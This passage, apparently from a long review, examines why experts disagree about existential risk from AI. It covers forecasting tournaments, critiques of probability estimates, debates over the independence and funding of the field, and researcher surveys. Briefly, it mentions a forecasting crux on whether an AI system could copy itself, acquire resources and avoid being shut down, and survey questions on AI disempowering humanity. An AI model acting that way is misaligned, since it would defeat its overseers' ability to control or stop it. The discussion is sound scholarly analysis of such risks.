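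The researchers also asked for cruxes, questions with an answer by about 2030 that would change participants' minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find a system that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants forecast how they would react to each answer. Those forecasts imply that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

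Part of the reason is arithmetical. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a worried person at 25 per cent who finds a fairly informative question. There is one chance in five that the answer will bring her down to 6.2 per cent, and four in five that it will take her up to 29.7. The average of the two has to be 25:

0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25

If it weren't, she would already have reason to change her estimate. A sceptic at 1 per cent might move to 3.4 or 0.4 per cent, depending on the answer to a question of similar quality. Their estimates end up far apart whatever they learn.

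The two groups disagreed less about the distant future. Both gave about a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically important areas by 2100. The worried group gave a 40 per cent chance, and the sceptics 30 per cent, to a set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years that included extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery. But the median worried participant expected that in 2045 AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

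The researchers found two different starting points behind these dates. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and concluded that a less intelligent species does badly when a more intelligent one appears. Each side had in effect picked a reference class, and after eight weeks of discussion neither had found a reason to prefer the other's.

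Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, reached a compatible result from different material. They used language models to break down arguments by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk from AI. The two sides rarely disagreed about present facts or about whether extinction would be bad. They differed over what would happen and what would cause it. Podcast guests are an unusual sample, but the finding counts against the idea that worried people and sceptics simply have different values.

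It also isn't obvious that the two sides should want different policies. One sceptic in the FRI study wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason to respond differently to a 1 per cent than to a 25 per cent chance that most of humanity would die.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should ignore all these numbers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways a forecaster might justify a probability to someone who doubts it, and argue that none works for extinction from AI.

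One way to estimate a probability is to count past cases, as insurers do. The choice of cases always involves judgment, and Tetlock has argued that even events that look unique belong to some wider class. In 2015, for instance, people wondering whether Greece would leave the euro could look at failed negotiations or at countries withdrawing from treaties. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for geopolitics. But the classes that forecasters have tried for AI include extinct animals, the industrial revolution and accidents with many deaths, and none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. Extrapolating from deaths that AI has already caused would probably give a tiny risk, as the pseudonymous blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, but that estimate would apply to today's systems and not to the ones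 people fear.

Another way is to deduce the probability from a theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids, even though no one has seen a large one hit the Earth. They have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extend the relationship between size and frequency to bigger ones. They can also use physics and data from nuclear tests to calculate how big an asteroid would have to be for its dust to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. For AI, some researchers have estimated when computers will do as many calculations as a human brain, but that estimate is shaky and has no bearing on whether people would keep control.

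That leaves the forecaster's own judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They point to the spread of answers in the tournament, where a quarter of the AI experts gave 12 per cent or more for extinction by 2100, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on FRI's graph. The forecasters' written explanations don't help to choose between these estimates, because they are speculation that anyone might offer. One forecaster imagined AI cooling the planet to make computers run faster, and another imagined it leaving the Earth alone and looking for resources in space.

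Unlike Gigerenzer at his strictest, Kapoor and Narayanan don't object in principle to probabilities for one-off events, and they don't mind if companies or private donors use them. Their objection is to governments using them to justify restricting what people may do, for example by banning the open release of AI models. They argue that a state owes the people it restricts a justification that doesn't depend on beliefs they could reasonably reject, and that someone else's hunch doesn't meet this standard. Critics have sometimes read this as a rejection of all probabilities for one-off events. *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), an episode of the podcast Doom Debates, accused Kapoor and Narayanan of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning.

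### Why a good record says little about rare events

Superforecasters have excellent records, which they might cite to support estimates they can't explain. But the usual scores barely reflect how a forecaster handles very small probabilities.

The tournament's own medians for AI extinction by 2100, 3 per cent and 0.38 per cent, illustrate this. If AI hasn't killed everyone by then, someone who said 3 per cent gets a Brier score of 0.0018 and someone who said 0.38 per cent gets 0.00003, where lower is better. The difference is less than 0.002. Either of them could have gained 0.012, over six times as much, by saying 71 per cent instead of 70 about one ordinary event that happened. Someone who exaggerates every remote danger eightfold can therefore easily finish ahead of a rival who doesn't, by forecasting elections slightly better.

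Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer different sets of questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always knows and states the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1 per cent, so she overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. They ask how many questions it would take to be 95 per cent sure that F scores better than G.

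Call G's minimum ε, here 0.01. The two differ only on the fraction ε of questions where the true probability is lower than that, and there they differ only slightly. On the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened, F's average advantage is of the order of ε², or one in ten thousand. On the Brier score it is of the order of ε³, or one in a million. Luck makes individual scores vary far more than this, with a variance of about 0.1, so after N questions the average is still off by about

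√(0.1 / N)

For this error to be smaller than F's advantage, N must be on the order of 1/ε⁴ (about a hundred million questions) for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ (about a trillion) for the Brier score.

The totals are so large partly because F and G answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would affect both equally, and about a hundred thousand would be enough. Checking only the rare events is quicker still. Suppose G gives 1 per cent to each of 300 unrelated dangers and none of them happens. If her figures were right, there would be only a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, chance of that, so she has probably been overestimating the risks. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they call this kind of error undetectable. But detecting it requires collecting several hundred rare dangers and waiting for the results, and a forecaster who did well on dam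 failures and volcanic eruptions might still do badly on AI.

Scoring rules may also push estimates upwards. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so a forecaster considering a wide range of probabilities should avoid the bottom of it. Someone who thinks 0.1 and 10 per cent equally plausible does best to report the average, about 5 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor give this as one reason to suspect that estimates are inflated. Another is that worried people tend to take up AI research or forecasting. Yet an expected-value calculation also requires the average, which misleads only readers who take it for the forecaster's typical guess. The concern about who takes up forecasting applies poorly to the tournament's superforecasters, since few had any connection with effective altruism and their estimates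 were low.

### Recht on where statistics works

Benjamin Recht, who studies machine learning at the University of California, Berkeley, makes a broader argument in his book *The Irrational Decision*, published in March 2026. Rationalists like to cite the psychologist Paul Meehl, who found that statistical formulas often predict better than experienced clinicians. According to *AI has limits, even if many AI people can't see them*, a review by Recht's friend Henry Farrell in Programmable Mutter, Recht accepts the finding but not the conclusion usually drawn from it. He argues that formulas win where the outcome is clearly defined, the data are good and there are comparable cases. Researchers can fairly compare people and formulas only where those conditions are met, so the many studies in which formulas won are little evidence about other kinds of problem.

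Extinction from AI plainly fails the test's requirements for comparable cases and data. Whether it also fails the requirement for a clear definition depends on the question. FRI's threshold of 5,000 survivors is clear enough. But existential risk also covers the permanent loss of humanity's potential. In the adversarial collaboration, this included a collapse lasting at least a million years, which nobody alive today could confirm.

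This removes one reason for trusting calculation over judgment, but it doesn't make judgment trustworthy, and the forecasters in the tournament mostly used judgment anyway. In a mixed review, the programmer Jeremy Kun (2026) reports that Recht wants moral values and expertise that is hard to measure to guide such decisions, and wants societies to keep the power to change rules that stop working. Kun complains that Recht never explains what the alternative ways of knowing are. The advice about changing rules is sound for most policies, but it helps least with extinction, because nobody would be left to change a rule that had allowed it.

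### Whether a government can do without a number

The usual reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that decisions imply probabilities whether or not anyone writes them down. Suppose a government could spend $10 billion on a programme that would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction, whatever that risk is. If officials value a life at $1 million, the eight billion people now alive are worth $8 × 10¹⁵ in this calculation, and the programme is worth its cost when

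p × 0.1 × $8 × 10¹⁵ > $10¹⁰

where p is the probability of extinction without the programme. This comes to any p above 1 in 80,000. Officials who believe the programme would work and still turn it down are acting as if the risk were lower than that. If their reason is that no one can justify a figure for p, they have in practice set it to zero, and no one can justify that figure either.

The reply is a strong argument against a government doing nothing, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't recommend that. They favour policies that would be helpful on balance even if the risk were negligible, and they put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict AI. A reader of their essay asked why policies shouldn't also have to be helpful if the risk is high. He also noticed that they call restrictions on AI development "likely to increase x-risk". That is a judgment about the probability of extinction,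 and they can't use it against restrictions while holding that such judgments are too unreliable for policy.

Another reader raised a difficulty missing from the $10 billion example. To judge how much a programme would change a risk, an official needs to know what the risk would be without it. This baseline is simple for asteroids, because they don't respond to what people do. But companies already try to make AI systems controllable, since customers want products that follow instructions, so it is unclear what "the risk if nobody acts" would mean. Most published estimates don't specify how much effort they assume people will make, so an official can't work out how far additional effort would reduce the risk.

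Molly Hickman, who worked on FRI's tournament and later joined the forecasting site Metaculus, defends the probabilities more modestly. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), she argues that they complement scenarios and verbal predictions, and that they let people check who has been right about AI so far. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the second point. They support forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, where forecasters can build a track record, provided that the questions measure something useful. They object to Metaculus's question about human-level AI because it covers only exam results.

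Forecasters can also express ignorance by giving a range instead of picking one number or refusing to. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a die with a star on one face, no star on two, and three faces that may or may not have one. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1 in 6 and at most 4 in 6. The lower figure is the chance the evidence establishes, and the higher one is the most it allows. A range for extinction would probably be very wide, and a government would still have to decide how cautious to be within it. But a range, unlike a single figure of 3 per cent, shows how much of the answer comes from evidence and how much from caution. A risk researcher told Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, that the precision needed depends on the choice being made, because people care about such figures only in relation to specific decisions.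 For example, if a measure is worth taking at any risk above 0.1 per cent, the superforecasters and the experts don't need to settle their argument first.

### How the forecasters have fared

By 2025, FRI could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, counting each date as a separate question. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated AI, superforecasters more so. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened.

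| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four surprises aren't independent, because the same advances in language models lay behind all of them. If they were independent, multiplying the probabilities in each column would make the experts' view of AI progress about 65 times better supported than the superforecasters'. If they amount to a single surprise, the evidence still favours the experts, by a factor of between two and four.

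Their advantage didn't extend to the other subjects. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts in their own fields were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, and the experts' errors were larger. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but on average individual forecasters didn't beat a rule that extended existing trends.

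In *The Extinction Tournament*, Alexander had already noted the same pattern in two of the tournament's other questions. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of training an AI system by 2024 was $35 million, but OpenAI's GPT-4 had already cost $63 million, according to a leak. The superforecasters expected an AI to pass a Turing test, by passing for a human in conversation, in 2060, and the experts expected this in 2045. Alexander thought GPT-4 was already very close and that AI was on track to pass by the 2030s.

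Some forecasters have also overestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes people who expected AI to score about 90 per cent on a programming test by the end of 2025, but the best score was near 80.

Some of the superforecasters' scepticism rested on the assumption that the world changes slowly, which has proved a poor guide to AI. But this does not show that they were wrong about extinction, because their low estimates never depended mainly on slow progress. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration, most of them superforecasters, were as confident as the worried group that very powerful AI would arrive by 2100. In a survey after the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 per cent to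 1 per cent, and the experts' from 2 per cent to 6 per cent. Assuming fast progress therefore reduces the gap from about ninefold to sixfold. The remaining disagreement is about whether such systems would want to harm people, whether they could reach everyone, and whether governments would respond in time, and no benchmark score bears directly on any of these.

FRI also found no link between accuracy on the 38 questions and belief in extinction. Participants who had forecast the near future well held the full range of opinions about 2100. The next large batch of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have declared by then that human-level AI exists, which the superforecasters gave a 1 per cent chance and the experts 9 per cent. A researcher quoted by Big Think thinks it will take 10 to 20 years even to begin finding out whether good short-term forecasters are also good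 long-term forecasters.

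## Cremer and Kemp's "Democratising Risk" and the independence of the field

It is hard to find judges of extinction risk who have no ties to the people most worried about it. Many of the experts in FRI's tournament had attended effective altruism meetups, and Open Philanthropy paid for the adversarial collaboration that followed. In December 2021, two researchers inside the field argued that such ties had shaped it from the beginning. Carla Zoe Cremer worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, and Luke Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they wrote that a small, like-minded group had defined existential risk for everyone else, and that the group's hopes for the future affected which dangers it studied and which remedies it considered.

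### The "techno-utopian approach"

Cremer and Kemp use this name for a combination of three beliefs: transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Total utilitarianism holds that people should bring about as much well-being as possible, so creating a new happy person counts as a gain. Strong longtermism holds that in at least some decisions the effects on the far future should come first. Someone who accepts all three will think a galaxy full of enhanced people, or of minds running on computers, is so valuable that losing it would be worse than almost anything that could happen to people alive now.

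Bostrom built these hopes into his definition of existential risk. In his 2013 paper, humanity suffers an existential catastrophe if it never reaches "technological maturity", meaning roughly as much control over nature as is physically possible. Cremer and Kemp point out that a billion years of fair and sustainable life on Earth without much new technology would then belong in the same category as a nuclear war that killed everyone.

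Ord's definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, sounds more neutral, but people have to decide what that potential is before they can tell what threatens it. Ord suggests making humanity safe first and settling the question afterwards, in a "Long Reflection". Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can know when humanity is safe without knowing what it needs to be safe from. They make an exception for extinction, which nearly everyone wants to avoid, so their objection has little force against an argument that AI might kill everyone. It applies much more to outcomes like humanity's permanent loss of power in Carlsmith's final premises.

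Few people hold all three beliefs. In a survey that Cremer and Kemp cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers judged actions purely by their consequences, and only some of those were total utilitarians. The field also depends on a few very rich donors. By December 2021, Open Philanthropy alone had made $196 million in grants on potential risks from AI, though not all of that concerned existential risk. In a version published as a book chapter, Cremer and Kemp (2024) add that the approach suits the interests of elites who are helping to create the danger.

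Cremer and Kemp accept that an unusual moral view may be correct, but they object to the field relying on one while advising governments, as it had begun to do. The UN Secretary-General had mentioned existential risks in a report on his plans, and Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, had cited Ord.

Cremer and Kemp also think the field assesses risk crudely. Its researchers list hazards and ask which could kill everyone, whereas disaster researchers also study how exposed and vulnerable people are, and what harm the response might do. For example, spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet probably wouldn't cause a catastrophe by itself, but temperatures would jump if a war stopped the spraying. They argue that asking only whether one hazard could kill everyone favours AI over climate change, because nobody can rule out a speculative story. This is a good reason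 to study how dangers interact, but it doesn't show that AI is ranked too high, since a lack of data can hide a large risk as easily as a small one.

Cremer and Kemp's most serious worry is that fear of extinction could justify oppression. In 2019 Bostrom suggested that if some future invention made it easy for individuals to destroy civilisation, only strong global governance and constant surveillance might prevent it, perhaps using compulsory "freedom tags" with cameras and microphones. Several readers complained that Cremer and Kemp had presented this conditional argument as a recommendation, and that Bostrom had discussed the dangers of surveillance at length. Cremer answered that Bostrom had published it in a policy journal, with a box of policy implications, so what mattered was how people in power might use it. The readers were right about the text, and *Democratising Risk* would have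 been stronger if it had stated Bostrom's condition and then argued that he underrated the dangers of surveillance.

### What a more democratic field would change

Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study the likelihood of catastrophes separately from the ethics of humanity's future, to state their assumptions, and to borrow methods from climate science. They also call for a wider range of people in the field and for citizens' assemblies to review its policy recommendations before governments adopt them.

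Cremer and Kemp argue that democratising the field would make it more accurate as well as fairer, citing work by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which diverse groups of problem-solvers outperform groups of individually better ones. Hong and Page assume that everyone who sees two solutions will agree on which is better. People who disagree about the value of a vast future, or about the odds of a disaster nobody has observed, don't meet that condition.

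In the survey by Coleman and colleagues, Americans thought extinction about as likely as specialists did, but gave preventing it a low priority. A more representative field might therefore estimate similar probabilities but spend less on prevention. Longtermists would answer that this approach leaves out most of the people affected, because future generations can't take part.

Another reply, from an EA Forum reader, was that every moral outlook does best if its followers concentrate on what they care about most. Longtermists may be over-represented in research on extinction, but other outlooks dominate nearly everywhere else. This argument works for choosing a research topic, but it fails once the researchers recommend surveillance or a ban on a technology, because those policies would affect everyone.

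Cremer and Kemp also asked why the field so rarely considered stopping dangerous technologies. Its leading writers preferred "differential technological development", which means speeding up protective inventions and slowing down risky ones. Cremer and Kemp doubted that anyone could steer technology so precisely, and pointed out that a 1976 treaty seems to have ended military research on changing the weather. This part of the paper has dated. Yudkowsky, one of the people they associated with technological optimism, called in 2023 for a worldwide halt to large AI training runs, a remedy they thought the approach excluded.

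### What happened when they circulated it

In a forum post also titled *Democratising Risk*, Cremer described writing the paper as the most emotionally draining work she and Kemp had done. They published the 28th version, after comments from more than 20 reviewers, about half of whom they had chosen expecting disagreement. She wrote that they lost friends, collaborators and mentors. Some reviewers tried to stop publication, mostly because they feared it would offend major donors, and senior scholars said privately that people who criticised central figures could lose their funding. Other effective altruists gave careful and friendly criticism, and many privately thanked the pair for saying what they wouldn't dare to say themselves.

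Cremer and Kemp said they didn't know whether the fears about funding were justified. Several funders quickly answered that they weren't. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, offered to fund more criticism, and someone at Open Philanthropy wrote that whoever had issued the warnings didn't speak for it. Such promises are easy to make, and a better test would be whether critics went on to receive grants at the same rate as comparable researchers. But even if the fear of losing money is mistaken, it can silence people just as effectively.

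The post drew more than three hundred comments. One reader called the paper poorly argued because it took on too much at once and ignored the best replies, and added that funders had a responsibility to limit the reach of wrong and harmful arguments. Others found this alarming. One commenter asked whether it was wrong for an animal rights charity to prefer applicants who care about animals. A charity may have that preference, but it will learn nothing from its researchers if it also decides which conclusions they should reach.

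Readers later discovered that Émile Torres, a fierce critic of longtermism, had worked with Kemp on an early draft, and some thought it deceptive not to have disclosed this. Cremer, who posts on the forum as CarlaZoeC, replied that the published paper was entirely different and that the hostile reviewers she had described knew nothing of Torres's involvement. She said she and Kemp had worried that Torres's name would lead effective altruists to dismiss the arguments. She also said that people had been kind to her since publication.

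Her proposals for reform had less success. She had sent MacAskill a list that included protection for whistleblowers, more openness about grants and giving more people a say in how to spend the money. He said he was busy and would pass it to his team, and she heard nothing more. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and it emerged that its founder Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's largest donors, had taken customers' money. Cremer claimed that her reforms would have made it easier for people with doubts to raise them, but not that they would have prevented what happened.

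### Karnofsky's assessment of the Singularity Institute

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, had a very different experience when he published a long critique of the Singularity Institute on LessWrong in May 2012. He advised against donating to the institute because he thought its arguments, if people accepted them, were more likely to increase the risk of an AI disaster than to reduce it.

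The institute hoped to work out a safe goal in theory and give it to an extremely powerful AI system. Karnofsky thought this would be very dangerous even if the theory looked right, since any mistake could be fatal. He also thought the institute had overlooked a safer design. Google Maps calculates and displays the best route, but it doesn't drive the car. A very intelligent "tool" of this kind could recommend actions and leave people to decide. He considered the institute's picture of the future too specific to be likely. He also doubted the organisation itself, because few distinguished outsiders had endorsed it and its staff believed they were unusually rational but had achieved little to confirm it.

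Yudkowsky replied that drivers can leave route-finding to a tool because they know what makes a route good and can check the answer. For harder problems, he argued, a system would have to search through plans too complicated for anyone to check. A plan chosen by the wrong standard could be just as harmful if people carried it out themselves. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, accepted many of the criticisms of its management and described how he was addressing them. Karnofsky's post was among the most highly rated on LessWrong for years.

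Events have partly supported both sides. The first widely used language models answered questions and left decisions to people, much as Karnofsky imagined. But companies soon turned them into agents that act on their own, because customers found agents more useful. This suggests that people may not settle for tools, even if tools are safer.

In 2016 Karnofsky announced that he had changed his mind and considered AI risk very important, and Open Philanthropy, which he led, gave the renamed institute $500,000 despite strong reservations about its research. Cremer and Kemp cite his later essays on "the most important century" as an example of the approach they criticise. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists his estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe as 50 per cent. He joined Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, in 2025.

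A defender of the community can say that it rewarded its best critic with attention and then persuaded him, while a sceptic can say that he came to agree with its members after years of talking to them, and that his foundation's grants then made it harder for anyone else in the field to disagree. His history can't show which account is closer to the truth, but it does show that harsh criticism could be popular on LessWrong in 2012, when the institute was small and nobody's career depended on a large foundation's opinion of it.

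### Money, publication and deference

In April 2023, Thorstad, the philosopher who recalculated the value of preventing extinction, began a series of blog posts on how the effective altruism movement forms its beliefs. He described several ways its conclusions might become distorted, and presented them as topics to investigate rather than proven faults.

Money is one influence on the field. Donors can make a subject look respectable by paying for institutes at famous universities and for conference prizes, and they can draw researchers to it from other subjects. They can also affect opinions without meaning to, by funding work that seems right to them. The first two effects are hard to deny, since donors *intend* to increase research on neglected subjects. Only the effect on opinions would make the field's conclusions less trustworthy.

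Medical researchers look for this kind of bias by comparing manufacturer-funded drug trials with other trials. Researchers could similarly compare estimates from people who depend on these donors with estimates from equally expert people who don't. They could also follow the same people before and after their first grant, to see whether funding changed their opinions or went to people who already agreed with the donors. One of Thorstad's examples, a prize of up to $1.5 million for short arguments about AI risk, is weak evidence of bias because the fund that offered it, which Bankman-Fried backed, would pay for arguments that moved its estimates in either direction.

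Thorstad also worries about the movement's use of blogs, forums and commissioned reports to spread many of its ideas. Reviewers of these often share the writer's outlook and can't reject the work, whereas a journal's anonymous referees can. The way to test this would be to have independent referees review both influential reports and ordinary academic papers, then compare how many serious errors they find in each.

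In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) checked ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their own limitations, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. With only ten papers, the true share citing any of these could be as high as 28 per cent, and one person did all the checking. The study also had no matching sample from other parts of computer science, so it is unclear whether alignment research does worse than they do.

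Peer review isn't enough by itself. Bostrom's 2013 paper passed it with a large arithmetical error, while the best objections to Thorstad's recalculation came from Ord and Keys in forum comments. Forum users seem good at finding errors they can recognise, but they are less likely to expose an assumption that nearly all of them share. Outside referees would be most useful for finding those assumptions.

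Thorstad's third concern is deference to celebrated figures. He singles out Yudkowsky, whom he accuses of a record of bombastic and inaccurate predictions. If members simply adopted their leaders' opinions, their estimates of the risk should cluster around the leaders' estimates and move when the leaders change their minds. But answers to the LessWrong census varied widely, and most were far below Yudkowsky's near-certainty. Members might still defer to him about which dangers deserve attention, and the census can't rule that out.

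Small, isolated groups are more vulnerable. In a 2025 article for the magazine *Asterisk*, Ozy Brennan, a rationalist, examined how several harmful splinter groups reasoned. Their members believed that the world's future depended on them, followed abstract arguments to conclusions that most people would have rejected at once, and lost touch with friends who might have objected. Brennan's account covers only a few groups, so it can't show how most rationalists form their opinions, but it suggests that ordinary jobs and friends outside the community are useful safeguards.

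### What other AI researchers think

Surveys suggest that worry about AI is not only the product of a closed circle, because AI researchers outside it do not treat the danger as negligible. Katja Grace's organisation AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences several times. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes a question from the 2023 survey, which asked how likely future advances in AI were to wipe out humanity or to disempower it just as permanently and severely. The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5 per cent and an average of 16.2 per cent.

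The next survey collected answers from 1,580 researchers in 2024. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports that over half put the chance of such an outcome at 10 per cent or more, and 72 per cent wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. Most respondents were academics with no company affiliation. In Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart's 2023 survey, between 38 and 51 per cent had put the chance at 10 per cent or more, depending on the question's wording. The later result may therefore reflect growing concern or only a different choice of question.

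The answers depend heavily on the wording. When one 2023 version of the question specified that the disaster would happen because people couldn't control advanced AI, the median answer rose to 10 per cent, although a disaster with one particular cause can't be more likely than a disaster with any cause. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual contradicted himself, but the conjunction fallacy would produce this pattern. Knowing how AI works doesn't make these researchers good at estimating the probability of extinction.

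People who worry about AI may also be more willing to answer a survey about it. Only 15 per cent of those invited took part in 2023. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that the organisers worked hard to avoid this kind of bias, and that another large survey of researchers had a response rate of 4 per cent. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered what would follow if worried people were three times as likely to respond. Let s be the share of respondents who are worried and k how many times likelier they are to answer. The share of all researchers who are worried is then

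(s / k) / (s / k + 1 − s)

If 40 per cent of respondents are worried and k is 3, the true share is about 18 per cent. With an overall response rate of 15 per cent, this would mean that about a third of worried researchers and a ninth of the others answered. Even with such a strong bias, nearly one researcher in five would give at least a 10 per cent chance to extinction or something comparably bad. The same correction would reduce the 2024 result from a half to a quarter.

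The Scientific American headline *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* is a fair warning about the news coverage, which tended to treat the survey's median as a scientific finding. The organisers aren't neutral either, since AI Impacts is based in Berkeley and has long had close ties to the rationalist community, but the answers came from thousands of people with no such ties.

Researchers' estimates are well below those of people immersed in the subject. The median among leaders of existential-risk work was 25 per cent for a similar outcome. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at a Harvard event about AI risk averaged 50.5 per cent before the speakers began. The audience was asked what would happen if AI development went on unimpeded, and capabilities had advanced a lot since 2023, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Even so,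 a gap this wide suggests that people who seek out the subject are a poor guide to what other informed people think.

The survey therefore counts against the strongest form of the charge, that only insiders take the danger seriously, but is consistent with the weaker charge that insiders overestimate the danger. The researchers' opinions are also not entirely independent, because many had heard Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's arguments by 2023. In a more recent survey, more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*).

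### Whether the worry serves AI companies

By 2026 some AI companies were themselves calling for a coordinated slowdown. Critics suspected them of talking about extinction to make their products sound powerful, to draw attention away from present harms, or to persuade governments to let only a few large firms build AI. Alexander replies that these theories are "clearly false". Besides the survey, he cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both began campaigning about the danger in 2023. They shared computing's Turing Award with Yann LeCun, who isn't worried and runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

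Alexander also lists people who gave up money to speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying the company was "gambling with our lives". Dario Amodei, who now leads Anthropic, was discussing the danger with Yudkowsky in 2013, before he worked in technology or had an AI company to promote.

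This is convincing evidence that many of the warnings are sincere. Alexander also says that unaffiliated experts are "just as concerned" as those in companies, but the survey results he cites don't compare the two groups. He counts Hinton as independent, though Hinton worked at Google for a decade before resigning. And a company can benefit from a rule its founders sincerely believe in, so governments still need to examine whether a proposed rule would shut out competitors.

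The 2013 conversation makes it unlikely that Amodei invented the worry to sell a product. But it also places one of the industry's most powerful people in the same small circle as Yudkowsky before the industry took its present form. This is awkward for rationalists because it is close to what Cremer and Kemp were complaining about.

The economist Glen Weyl once treated the rationalists and the technology industry as almost the same thing, and used the community as a symbol of Silicon Valley's unaccountable power. In *Why I was Wrong to Demonize Rationalism* (2021), he withdrew his attacks and called the piece "more a confession and warning than an apology". He now thought that most of the industry cared far less about ideas than rationalists did, and far more about getting rich. Rationalists worry about technology more than others in Silicon Valley do, so they could be allies in slowing the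 race to build AI.

Weyl withdrew some of his criticism, but he still found the community less diverse than the technology industry and thought it welcomed unfamiliar ideas mainly when people expressed them in its own style of argument. He based this partly on reading a few dozen of its most cited posts, which is a small sample. But the point about style is more precise than the general charge of insularity, and someone could test it by posting the same argument in different styles and comparing how readers respond.

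### Buterin's objection to building it first

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has funded AI safety research and has admired Alexander since he was a teenager. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (November 2026), he attacks Alexander's advice to AI company employees. Under SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"), employees who think their company is recklessly building something that could end the world should resign and warn governments and the press.

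Alexander opposes SURA because he wants to keep open what he calls "plan C". Under this plan, companies that take alignment seriously get as far ahead as they can. When AI is about to become dangerously powerful, they pause together, use their lead to make it safe, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up.

Buterin thinks this amounts in practice to the cruder view that one's own side must win the race. He reminds Alexander of an essay from the 2010s that praised logical debate because it favours whoever is right, whereas violence works equally well for anyone. Like violence, building powerful AI first works whether or not the builder is right. If three companies each believe they are the careful one, all three speed up, and none gets the lead that the plan requires. Buterin thinks the Bay Area's AI circles used to seek agreement among many different people and now trust a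 small group of allies.

A serious argument for Alexander's position is that if careful researchers leave and their companies carry on without them, the least careful people will make the most important decisions. Resigning helps only if it slows the race or changes what governments do. Buterin says he has only medium confidence in his view. But Plan C needs a lead of many months, a company willing to stop while it is winning, and a reliable way to tell when AI is about to become dangerous. Outsiders can't check whether a company meets these conditions unless it gives them access, and they would bear the consequences if it had misjudged itself.

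## Gebru and Torres's TESCREAL paper and the view from algorithmic fairness

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres want people to stop trusting the study of existential risk, whereas Cremer and Kemp wanted to reform it. In "The TESCREAL Bundle", which the journal *First Monday* published in April 2024, Gebru and Torres trace the rationalist community and several related movements to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that these movements are behind the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost any intellectual task, and that nobody can build such a system safely.

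Gebru is one of the best-known researchers in algorithmic fairness. In 2018 she and Joy Buolamwini tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. Fairness researchers usually study harms like this, which they can measure in products already on sale. Gebru left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models, and later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Torres is a philosopher who was a longtermist for years before turning against the movement.

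### What the acronym covers

| Movement | Central idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to overcome their biological limits |
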